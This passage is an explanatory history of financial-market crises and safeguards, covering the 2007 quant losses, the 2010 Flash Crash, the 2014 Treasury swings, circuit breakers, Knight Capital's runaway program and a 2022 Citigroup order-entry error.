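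Khandani and Lo estimated leverage from the decline in the strategy's profits. Before trading costs, it earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 but only 0.15% in 2006. To match its 1998 returns in 2006, a fund would have needed long and short positions totaling about eight times its capital, up from twice its capital in 1998. The last column of the table therefore shows the basic returns multiplied by four.

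| Date in August 2007 | S&P 500 | Strategy at 2:1 | Strategy at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 6 | +2.4% | +0.5% | +2.0% |
| Tue 7 | +0.6% | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| Wed 8 | +1.4% | −2.8% | −11.3% |
| Thu 9 | −3.0% | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Fri 10 | 0.0% | +5.9% | +23.7% |

A fund that held the leveraged portfolio all week would have finished only about 5.5% down. One that halved its positions on Thursday evening, as a loss limit might have required, would have missed half the rebound and finished about 15% down. Many funds cut their positions. Nobody could know on Thursday that prices would recover, and a fund at this leverage had already lost about a quarter of its money in three days.

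Khandani and Lo infer from this pattern that at least one large market-neutral fund or bank trading desk quickly sold off its portfolio on Tuesday and Wednesday, possibly to meet margin calls on mortgage investments or to reduce its overall risk. The sales hurt others with similar holdings, whose own risk limits then led them to sell. The overall stock market rose on those two days, which suggests that the seller's portfolio was itself market-neutral. Losses were heaviest in several groups of medium-sized companies, where such strategies are probably most attractive after trading costs. The rebound is the best evidence that selling pressure caused the losses, because bad news about the companies would have affected prices for longer.

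The funds had similar holdings partly because they searched the same historical data for patterns and many used the same commercial risk software. AI models trained on the same data could reproduce this uniformity. When Khandani and Lo tested their strategy on data from August 1998, the results showed almost no effect from the turmoil around LTCM. By 2007, more money was invested in such strategies, probably with more leverage, and more firms held both shares and credit investments.

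Their evidence is indirect, as they stress. They assumed the leverage rather than observing it, tested only one strategy, and could not tell whether the first seller acted under pressure or by choice. In a follow-up article, also titled *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, they used transaction records and found that the selling had started earlier than the daily figures suggested, with one burst on August 1 from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. and another on August 6 from the opening until 1 p.m. A simulated high-frequency market-making strategy lost heavily during the week of August 6 but was profitable before and after it. They concluded that firms had suddenly begun withdrawing money from market making on August 8, so the funds were selling while there were fewer buyers than usual.

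### How losses spread through borrowing

The model that Brunnermeier and Pedersen published in 2009 helps to explain how mortgage losses could affect unrelated shares. Its speculators, who stand for market makers, banks and hedge funds, buy from customers who need to sell before other buyers arrive. They face a funding constraint:

total of (size of each position × margin per unit) ≤ the speculator's own money

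The total includes both long and short positions. A loss on mortgages reduces the right-hand side, so a speculator already at the limit has to reduce positions somewhere, possibly in shares.

The speculators put their scarce money wherever it earns the most per dollar of margin. As a result, the gap between an asset's price and its underlying value becomes proportional to its margin. If two assets have margins of $5 and $10, the second has twice the gap. When money gets tight, all the gaps widen together, and those of high-margin assets widen most. This part of the theory fits August 2007 less well, since Khandani and Lo suggest that the first seller may have sold its shares because they were easier to sell than its credit investments.

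Two feedback loops can worsen the initial loss. The loss spiral is the one-fund spiral described earlier, with borrowing limits in place of a leverage target. In the margin spiral, a falling price leads lenders to demand more margin on every unit, so even a speculator with no losses has to sell.

When customers are selling and speculators are at their limit, the model gives the fall in price for each dollar of capital that speculators lose:

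price fall per dollar lost = 1 ÷ [(2 ÷ γσ²) × m + (∂m/∂p) × x₁ − x₀]

Here m is the margin per unit, x₁ is the speculators' current position and x₀ is their previous position. γ is the customers' risk aversion and σ is the asset's volatility, so 2 ÷ γσ² is how many fewer units customers sell for each $1 fall in price. The middle term, ∂m/∂p, is the change in margin when the price rises by $1. It is negative if lenders raise margins as prices fall.

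Suppose the first term is 10. With constant margins and no earlier position, each dollar lost lowers the price by 10 cents. The fall is 14 cents if the margin term is −3, or 17 cents if speculators instead already held 4 units. With both, the denominator is 3 and the price falls by 33 cents, more than the two separate effects combined. The feedback factor is (3 + 4) ÷ 10, or 0.7.

Whether margins worsen a fall in prices depends on what lenders know. Lenders set margins equal to a VaR, large enough to cover all but the worst 1% of price moves. If they know that a price has fallen only because buyers are temporarily short of money, they can expect it to recover and safely ask for less margin. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call such margins stabilizing. More often, lenders see only the price. If large price moves tend to follow one another and buyers are rarely short of money, a sensible lender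 will take a sharp fall as a sign of more large moves and raise the margin, making margins destabilizing.

In the paper's numerical example, lenders of this second kind charge a margin of about 2.33 × (10 + 0.3 × the size of the latest price change). News lowers an asset's value from 130 to 120, and customers want to sell 30 units. At a price of 120 the margin is about 30, so speculators with 900 of their own money can buy roughly 30 units, which is just enough to hold the price there. But the market could also settle at about 94, where margins are higher and speculators can afford less. If speculators then lose 150 elsewhere, they can buy only about 25 units at 120. A lower price doesn't close the gap at first, because the margin rises. At 110, speculators can afford only 20 units, while customers still want to sell about 28. The price can no longer stay near 120, so a modest loss causes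 a sudden drop.

In the same model, losses do not affect prices as long as speculators have plenty of spare money. A market can therefore look perfectly liquid in data from ordinary days even when one more loss would make its liquidity collapse.

The margin on an S&P 500 futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000 in October 1987, and margins on these futures rose again in the crises of 1990, 1998 and 2007. At the end of trading on October 19, 1987, thirteen of the New York Stock Exchange's specialist firms had no money left to buy with. Both facts agree with the model, but lenders would also raise margins if they correctly expected more volatility, so the increases don't by themselves prove that margins caused prices to fall further.

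Brunnermeier and Pedersen also apply the idea to the wider financial crisis. They put subprime losses at several hundred billion dollars, about 5% of the value of the stock market, while stocks lost more than $8 trillion. They attribute the difference to spirals among indebted institutions. Spirals very likely contributed, but part of the fall must also have reflected the profits that companies were going to lose in the recession.

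### Protection for one firm

VaR limits are meant to stop a single firm from betting more than it can afford to lose. They also help managers restrain traders who would enjoy the gains from a large gamble but bear little of the loss. Margins protect lenders in much the same way. Some theory suggests that VaR limits can also help the wider system. In the model in *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle*, a VaR rule can worsen the effect of company defaults on banks, but under certain circumstances it dampens that effect.

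The ten-firm example supports the case for protecting individual firms, because each firm loses less by obeying its limit when the others sell. A firm that follows its limit loses about $102 million, ignoring the cost of selling into a falling market, while a firm that keeps its whole position as the other nine sell loses about $121 million. But if no firm had sold, each would have lost only $50 million.

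This does not answer the main criticism. Danielsson and colleagues call it a fallacy of composition to believe that the financial system is safe if each institution is safe. More accurate models at each firm would not fix the problem, because each firm's sale in the example is a reasonable response to what the others are doing. Khandani and Lo see the same problem before a crisis begins. All funds might be safer if they agreed to borrow less, but each would then earn more by breaking the agreement.

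Larger capital reserves help only if firms can use them. Danielsson and colleagues repeat the economist Charles Goodhart's story of a traveler who arrives at a station late at night and finds a single taxi. The driver refuses to take him because local rules require one taxi to be at the stand at all times. Danielsson and colleagues favor capital requirements that rise in good times and fall in bad ones, so that a bank under strain has capital it is allowed to lose. Even then, they expect firms to keep setting their traders' limits by VaR and lenders to keep raising margins in a downturn.

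To see the combined danger, supervisors would also have needed to know what hedge funds owned and owed. According to Khandani and Lo, no US agency had the authority in 2007 to collect that information from them.

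## 2010–2014: The Flash Crash and markets faster than human reaction

The losses of August 2007 built up over several days, but on May 6, 2010, the US stock market plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. The steepest part of the fall took less than five minutes. By then, high-frequency trading firms were among the most active buyers and sellers in large markets. Their computers can send and cancel orders within thousandths of a second, and the firms usually end the day owning very little. Unlike the New York specialists of 1987, most had no duty to keep trading. The programs described in this section mostly followed rules and formulas that people had written, and none of the official investigations blamed AI.

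### May 6, 2010, minute by minute

Worsening economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day, according to *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement by Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 index worth about $55,000 each, to hedge shares it owned. Regulators did not name the company, but it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

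The only rule in the company's program was to sell 9% as many contracts as the market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts, in which the company also took price and time into account, had lasted more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes for this one.

A busy market can usually absorb more selling, but volume also includes contracts that traders merely pass among themselves, so a program that sells in proportion to volume can accelerate its own selling. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to five trades over the next minute, as fast traders resell it to one another. If the program sells 9% of volume, every 100 contracts it sells add 45 to its sales in the next minute. With this feedback factor of 0.45, the program ends up selling about 1.8 times as fast as it would in response to other people's trading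 alone. With 12 trades per contract, the factor exceeds one and the program keeps accelerating.

Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what followed. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes much of the staff's account.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:32–2:41 | Fast traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs buy; the fast traders accumulate about 3,300 contracts |
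| 2:41–2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 contracts, and futures fall by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the morning's depth; the exchange pauses futures trading |
| 2:45:33 | Futures reopen and soon begin to recover |
| 2:40–3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices |
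| 3:08 | Futures are back near their level before the plunge |

An automatic check at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange caused the five-second pause. It stops trading if a chain of stop-loss orders is about to move the price by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. Traders could enter and cancel orders during the pause, but nothing traded until the market reopened with an auction. Five seconds is hardly enough time for a person to make a decision, so most of the new buy orders probably came from computers.

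As in 1987, arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to the stock market. At its low, the Dow was almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close. Some shares kept falling after futures had begun to recover. According to CME Group, the New York Stock Exchange switched Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture to a slower trading mode, but their prices continued to drop as orders went to other exchanges that may have had fewer buyers. Gregg Berman of the SEC told the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee that market makers in shares had pulled back.

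In some shares, the only orders left were stub quotes, placeholders at prices such as one cent or $100,000. Market makers posted them to meet a formal duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept them. But many small investors had placed stop-loss instructions that turned into orders to sell at any price. Accenture, which had been trading at about $40, briefly traded at one cent. Exchanges later cancelled trades at least 60% away from pre-crash prices, and regulators introduced new trading halts.

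### A long investigation and a disputed cause

The regulators' staff published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reported that the SEC had by then collected data on more than 19 billion traded shares and millisecond quotes for over 7,800 securities. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the full findings are dated September 30, almost five months after the crash, and an advisory committee's recommendations followed in February 2011.

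The full report gave the 75,000-contract order a central role, and critics soon challenged that conclusion. The data company Nanex argued that the seller never sent orders that would trade immediately, and so could not have pushed the price down by selling into existing bids. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later obtained the seller's records and found that half of its orders were market orders and half limit orders.

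The timing makes it less likely that the order alone caused the crash. The program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the remaining 40,000 after the price had reached its low. Kyle and Obizhaeva's method, which attributes roughly half of the 1987 crash to portfolio insurers, implies that an order of this size should have lowered prices by about 0.6%, but they fell by about 5%. The order probably lowered prices more than usual because the program sold so quickly in a market with few buyers.

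Other researchers looked for the cause of that weakness. Menkveld and Yueshen suggested that arbitrage between E-minis and the largest S&P 500 fund broke down, which would have cut the futures market off from buyers elsewhere. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara found that trading had been abnormally one-sided for hours, which would have given market makers reason to suspect that sellers knew more than they did. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this finding, reporting that their measure of this imbalance peaked after the crash.

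In April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program to place large sell orders slightly above the market price and move them whenever the price came close, so that they rarely traded. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders think heavy selling is coming. At times on May 6, 2010, his orders made up at least a fifth of the visible sell side of the E-mini book. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

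Sarao's plea doesn't settle whether he caused the crash. He turned the program off at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and he had spoofed on many other days when nothing comparable happened. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined the order book in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017) and judged it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash. His orders may have made a fragile market slightly worse. Official investigators spent months on the data but did not mention him in their 2010 findings.

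### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and his co-authors, several of whom had worked for the CFTC, had records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to 6, including the account on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behavior. An account that ended the day with a net position of at least 15% of its trading volume counted as a "fundamental" buyer or seller, most likely an institution investing for longer than a day. Intermediaries bought and sold all day but kept their net positions close to zero, with an average end-of-day position of no more than 5% of their volume. They called the 16 busiest intermediaries high-frequency traders and the other 190 or so market makers. They chose these intermediaries based on trading over the three days before the crash, so an account stayed in its group even if it behaved differently on May 6.

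The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, fundamental sellers sold roughly 30,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. Most of the difference went to what the researchers called opportunistic traders. Many of these were probably arbitrageurs, who could hold larger positions because they were selling shares at the same time.

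Kirilenko and colleagues compared price changes with changes in each group's holdings, second by second. On the three earlier days, market makers tended to buy when the price fell and sell when it rose, which steadies a market. High-frequency traders tended to do the opposite for the first few seconds. When they were net buyers in one second, the price usually rose in the next and stayed higher for at least 20 seconds. They also took a disproportionate share of the last contracts available at a given price just before the price moved. This is what one would expect from firms that can trade against quotes before slower firms update them.

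As prices fell on May 6, that relationship changed for market makers but not for high-frequency traders. High-frequency traders therefore did not start the crash by suddenly changing their behavior, but they did not normally absorb large sales either. When they sold their 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, the price dropped significantly further. The market makers held what they had bought until after the pause.

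*The Flash Crash* (2010), an earlier draft by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile by reacting to it. The published version makes no causal claim, because holdings and prices affect each other. It also covers only completed trades in one futures contract, so it cannot show who cancelled orders or what the same firms were doing in the stock market.

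### Why careful market makers leave together

A fast market maker's basic safety measure is to keep its holdings small. As they approach its limit, the firm lowers both its bid and its ask to attract buyers and discourage sellers. If that does not work, it sells at whatever price buyers are bidding. It also withdraws its quotes after a sudden price jump, which may mean that its data are wrong or that the exchange will later cancel the trades. The regulators' staff found that many firms' systems paused automatically for such reasons on May 6, 2010. Employees then had to decide whether to resume, trade by hand or stay out.

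Suppose that 16 firms each limit themselves to 250 contracts, or 4,000 in total, and halve their limits whenever volatility doubles. If volatility doubles while they all hold the maximum, they have to sell 2,000 contracts just as a large investor is trying to sell tens of thousands. A firm can get below its limit by selling to another firm in the group, but the group's total holdings fall only when someone outside it buys. Until then, the firms trade the same contracts among themselves. Trading volume therefore soared on May 6 while the fast traders' combined holdings barely grew.

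More cautious firms would make this worse, because each would have even less room for what the others want to sell. No firm wants to be the last one still quoting, since it would receive everyone's sales. Few firms keep more money in reserve. According to a theory by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang, which Kirilenko and colleagues use to interpret the crash, this is because staying ready to buy costs money every day, while very large one-sided orders are rare. Market makers therefore choose a capacity that is too small for those orders. When one arrives, the price has to fall far enough to attract reluctant buyers, even without bad news.

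### The Treasury market, October 15, 2014

The Flash Crash began with an unusually large order, but on October 15, 2014, US government bond prices swung violently without one. Staff of five US agencies reconstructed the day in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015).

At 8:30 a.m., retail sales figures came out slightly weaker than expected. Based on the previous two years, such a surprise should have lowered the yield on ten-year Treasuries by about 2 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Instead, the yield fell by 11 basis points in 25 minutes as buyers pushed bond prices up. Leveraged funds were closing record bets on higher short-term interest rates, which probably added to the downward pressure on yields. Market participants also told the agencies that some dealers who had sold protection against volatility had to hedge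 by buying as prices rose, but there was little data to check this.

Then, at 9:33, with no apparent news, the yield dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% in about six minutes and returned to 1.99% in the next five. Its range for the day was 37 basis points, which it had exceeded on only three days since 1998, each time after major policy news.

During those minutes, the orders waiting in the book were only about a fifth of the average for that time of day, and someone who wanted to trade $100 million of ten-year bonds would have had to accept prices far from the best quote. Yet the market was very liquid if judged by its volume, which was 6 to 10 times the usual level, and by its prices, which moved without gaps.

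The two main groups of market makers protected themselves in different ways. Principal trading firms, which trade with their own money almost entirely by computer, kept a narrow gap between bid and ask but offered to trade much smaller amounts. Banks widened the gap and for brief periods offered almost no bonds for sale on the main electronic platforms. As prices rose, the trading firms accounted for about 80% of the remaining orders near the best price, so the market depended most on these firms while they were offering to trade unusually small amounts.

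Trading firms also did much of the buying that pushed prices up. Staff examined individual algorithms and found that most of the firms' aggressive buying added to existing positions, rather than replacing bonds they had just sold as market makers. Some programs supplied liquidity while others bought as prices rose, and the firms' combined position hardly changed.

The rise may have ended because of how the exchange displays orders. Futures traders can see only the ten best prices on each side of the book. At about 9:39, the price had risen far enough to bring several large sell orders, posted earlier, into view. The price began to fall at about the same time, although most of these orders never traded. The timing suggests that the sight of these orders ended the rise, but does not prove it.

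Some firms turned off their automated quoting that morning and traded by hand or by voice. The bond platforms, unlike the futures exchange, had no circuit breakers. Nine months later, the agencies had found record trading volume, a thin order book and aggressive buying followed by aggressive selling, but no single cause. None of these conditions required an error or a trader in distress, so a pause designed to stop one faulty program would not necessarily help in such a case.

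### Price spikes shorter than a second

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for price moves too short for a person to switch off a trading program. They defined a crash as a US share's price falling at least ten times in a row without rising, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same move in the other direction. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the market.

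Johnson and his co-authors used a benchmark for human speed of roughly 0.65 seconds, the time a chess grandmaster needs to notice that her king is in check. Extreme price moves that lasted less than about a second were much more common than longer ones and had a different statistical pattern. They suggest that only simple strategies can run this fast, so many programs end up using similar ones and rush to the same side of the market. They also noted that these moves became more frequent before the 2008 financial crisis, especially in bank shares, but this is only a correlation.

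Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon responded to an earlier version of Johnson's work in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). They examined such crashes in the four most volatile months of 2006 to 2011 and traced most of them to intermarket sweep orders. A trader sends these orders to several exchanges at once, and each exchange can trade through its own book without checking whether another has a better price. US rules protected only the best quote on each exchange, not the orders behind it. One large order could therefore push the price through ten levels in a few milliseconds without any interaction between competing programs.

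The criticism weakens the claim that each event shows many programs trading at once, because a sequence of prices looks much the same whether one impatient trader or fifty programs produced it. Golub and his co-authors still found that liquidity worsened around the events and that existing quotes tended to disappear. No person could have intervened under either explanation. Most of these moves stayed within a single share, however, so their number is weak evidence about the chance of a market-wide crash, or about whether AI will make future crises faster.

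### Ordinary days and extreme ones

There is good evidence that computer trading makes markets cheaper to use most of the time. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld (2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's 2003 switch from clerks updating the best quotes by hand to automatic updates. The exchange switched a few groups of shares at a time, and computer trading increased in each group afterwards. By comparing shares that had switched with those that had not yet done so, the researchers could separate the effect of computer trading from other changes in the market.

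Spreads narrowed in large companies' shares, mainly because traders who posted quotes lost less to better-informed traders. The results for smaller companies were much weaker. The study measured all computer trading, including programs that carry out investors' orders, so it does not isolate the effect of high-frequency traders. It also notes that share prices were generally rising during the study period and that the benefits might not extend to turbulent markets.

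*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard et al., 2018) tested this directly, using NASDAQ data from 2008 and 2009 that identified trades by high-frequency firms. During the largest 0.1% of ten-second price moves in each share, these firms on average bought when others were selling and sold when others were buying, even when the price did not recover afterwards. The study found little evidence that they had caused the moves. CFTC research on futures markets was similarly favorable to high-frequency traders, according to *Prop traders, HFTs do not make markets less stable* (Chender, 2018). It attributed price swings to news and heightened volatility, though that does not explain what had heightened the volatility.

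Brogaard and his co-authors observed this support only during moves in single shares. When several shares made extreme moves at the same time, high-frequency traders took more liquidity than they supplied. Risk limits are a plausible reason. A firm that buys one falling share can offset much of the risk by selling similar shares or an index future. If many shares fall together, each purchase adds to the same bet, and the firm may reach its overall limit within seconds.

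## 2010–2022: Trading halts, kill switches and order limits

After the Flash Crash, US and European regulators tightened the rules for stopping automated trading. Four kinds of safeguard were in use in 2026.

| Safeguard | What sets it off | Level | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker (US) | A fall in the S&P 500 index | 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous close | Stops shares almost at once |
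| Price band (US) | Orders for one share at the edge of its band | 5%, 10% or 20% from a recent average for most shares | Blocks trades outside the band at once; pauses trading after 15 seconds |
| Order check | The trading firm's own software | The firm chooses | Acts before the order leaves the firm |
| Kill switch | Staff or software at the firm or the exchange | No common level | Cancels orders at once, but a person may need minutes to decide |

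All four follow fixed rules or human decisions, and the trading programs that failed in the cases below were not AI either.

### Halting the whole market

The first US market-wide circuit breakers date from 1988. They closed the stock market for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, which were then falls of 12% and 19%. By July 1996, share prices had risen so much that the same falls were only 4.5% and 7%, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). Exchanges raised the triggers in 1997, but the first halt, on October 27 of that year, still came after a fall of about 4.5%. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, and the Dow then fell to the second trigger, at about 7%. Exchanges later switched to percentage triggers and set the first at 10%, so the Flash Crash, when the market fell about 9%, did not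 cause a halt.

The present levels date from 2012. Trading in all US shares stops for at least 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. Each level can halt trading only once a day, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), so after the first halt the market can fall to 13% without another. Traders can enter and cancel many types of order during a halt, and shares then reopen through auctions. Certain firms must take part in a test of the system every year, most recently in April 2026, according to NYSE's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026).

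### Price bands for single shares

A market-wide halt does not help when a single share collapses, as Accenture did in the Flash Crash. In 2012, the SEC approved a second system, limit up-limit down (LULD). The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Plan Operating Committee, the group of exchanges that runs the system, explains its steps.

Two data processors average each share's trade prices over the past five minutes. They set a band around that average, and no trade may take place outside it. For shares above $3, the band is 5% either way for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others. For shares between $0.75 and $3, it is 20%. Many of these bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

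If a large company's share has an average price of $25, its lower limit is $23.75. When the cheapest sell order falls to $23.75 and nobody buys, a 15-second countdown starts. Trading continues if somebody buys the shares or the seller cancels within that time. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes. In 2025, shares and funds reached this 15-second stage 97,195 times, but only 10,763 pauses followed.

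Because the band follows the average, it catches sudden falls much better than steady ones. A share that lost 1% a minute would stay roughly 3% below its five-minute average, within a 5% band, and could lose almost half its value in an hour without triggering a pause.

Until late 2026, the bands applied only during the regular trading day. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) extends a looser version to trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., expected to start on December 6, 2026. The overnight bands are generally 20% wide on each side and stay fixed all night. Trading does not pause automatically when a price reaches a band, but the listing exchange can halt trading in a share until the night session ends.

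### August 24, 2015

Both systems were severely tested on Monday, August 24, 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower. The worst problems were in exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade on an exchange all day. Market makers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If the fund gets too cheap, they buy it and sell the shares it holds. They can do this only if they know what those shares are worth and can trade them.

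The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 a.m. on August 24, 2015, it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to an SEC staff study summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. In the opening minutes, the volume of orders near the best prices for exchange-traded funds and similar products was more than 90% below normal. An automatic rule also restricted short selling in more than 2,000 securities that day, which probably made it harder for market makers to hedge the funds they bought.

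Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that 1,058 of the pauses were in funds and similar products, rather than in the shares they held. Late openings in those shares were a larger obstacle to pricing the funds than pauses were. Late openings do not fully explain the funds' volatility, however, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time.

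The consulting firm Cornerstone Research compared three funds that track the S&P 500 for the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). Two followed the price of index futures fairly closely. Trading in the third paused twice, and between the pauses its bid-ask spread rose to more than 250 times its average. The pauses may have driven market makers away, or a shortage of market makers may have caused both the pauses and the wide spread. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes the argument that the five-minute pauses were too short for the underlying markets to settle, so some funds and thinly traded shares soon paused again.

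A flaw in the S&P 500 index kept the market-wide circuit breaker from triggering. The largest S&P 500 fund was down 7.8% at its low, but the published index fell by only 5.2% because it still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not opened in New York. With current prices, the index would very likely have fallen past the 7% trigger. Out-of-date prices had distorted the index in the same way on the morning of October 19, 1987. The company that calculates the index later started using prices from all exchanges, but in 2022 the SEC noted that the index still had no completely independent backup.

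### China and the magnet effect

On January 4, 2016, China began using its own market-wide circuit breaker. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on January 4 and again on January 7, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

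Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which traders who see a halt approaching rush to sell before it arrives and so trigger it. Suppose a fund needs cash by tomorrow morning. Selling everything now would cost it 1% more than selling gradually, but being unable to sell today would cost it 10%. The fund should rush if it thinks the chance of a closure is above one in ten. Each fund that rushes pushes the price closer to the limit and raises that chance for the rest. If the halt would last only 15 minutes and the delay would cost the fund 0.5%, it would never gain by rushing.

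On this reasoning, the Chinese design was close to the worst possible. After the first pause, prices had to fall only another two percentage points for the market to close for the day, and traders had the 15-minute pause to anticipate this. The two US triggers in October 1997 were also close together, at about 4.5% and 7%, and the market reached both.

In July 2016, a subcommittee advising the SEC recommended raising the first US circuit-breaker trigger from 7% to 10%. It cited evidence from China that selling pressure grew as the market approached 7%. The magnet effect could explain this, but people also sell more in falling markets that have no circuit breaker, and a few days of trading is too little data to separate the two causes.

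The United States got better evidence in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 set off the 7% breaker four times. The times and closing figures below come from the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021).

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | S&P 500 at its low | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| Thu 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
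| Mon 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| Wed 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked for shares and funds. More than 9,000 stopped trading on time, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Options and futures were slower to stop. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the four halts began, and Nasdaq later changed its options systems to remove the delay. Staff at the futures exchange learned of each halt on a conference call and manually stopped trading about a minute later, after about 4,400 more contracts had traded.

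A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that there was no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The index fell further after each halt but never reached 13%, though it came within a percentage point on March 16. On March 11, it fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching 7%. This is some evidence against a strong pull, but it does not show how traders behaved just before the halts. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had already fallen by their overnight limit of 5%, so traders had hardly any time to rush to sell. The index fell gradually to the trigger only on March 18. It has also never come near a 20% fall under the current rules. Traders would have the most to gain from rushing at that level, because the market would not reopen that day.

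The working group also believed that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC called the evidence inconclusive, partly because prices usually swing less as the morning goes on, even without a halt. But it found that the halts had caused no apparent harm, and made the breakers permanent.

### Checks before an order leaves the firm

Circuit breakers act only after prices have moved. In November 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, to stop bad orders earlier. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. Their systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, that have an unreasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule sets no numerical limits, so each broker chooses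 its own.

Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of US share trading, showed that a limit achieves little if it isn't connected to the trading system. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that in July 2012, Knight was updating the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that had stopped the old code once an order was complete.

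On August 1, the eighth server received 212 small customer orders and kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled them. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions, and it lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error in the old code, but staff generally did not read such messages. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to the system that sent the orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit could have stopped the program almost immediately. Staff searched for the cause while the program kept running. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working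 correctly, which made those servers run the old code as well. The SEC (2013) settled the case, its first under the market access rule, for $12 million.

The European Union's main securities law, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. Its standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, requires firms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders on every exchange. Firms must also test their programs away from the live market before using them, and their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. British rules similarly require trading limits, full testing and proper monitoring.

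On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London made a typing error that got past most of his firm's controls. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion. At 8:56 a.m., a window opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible. Sixty-five of the warnings were hard blocks, which the trader could not override, and these stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader overrode the other 646 without noticing the mistake. A second window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

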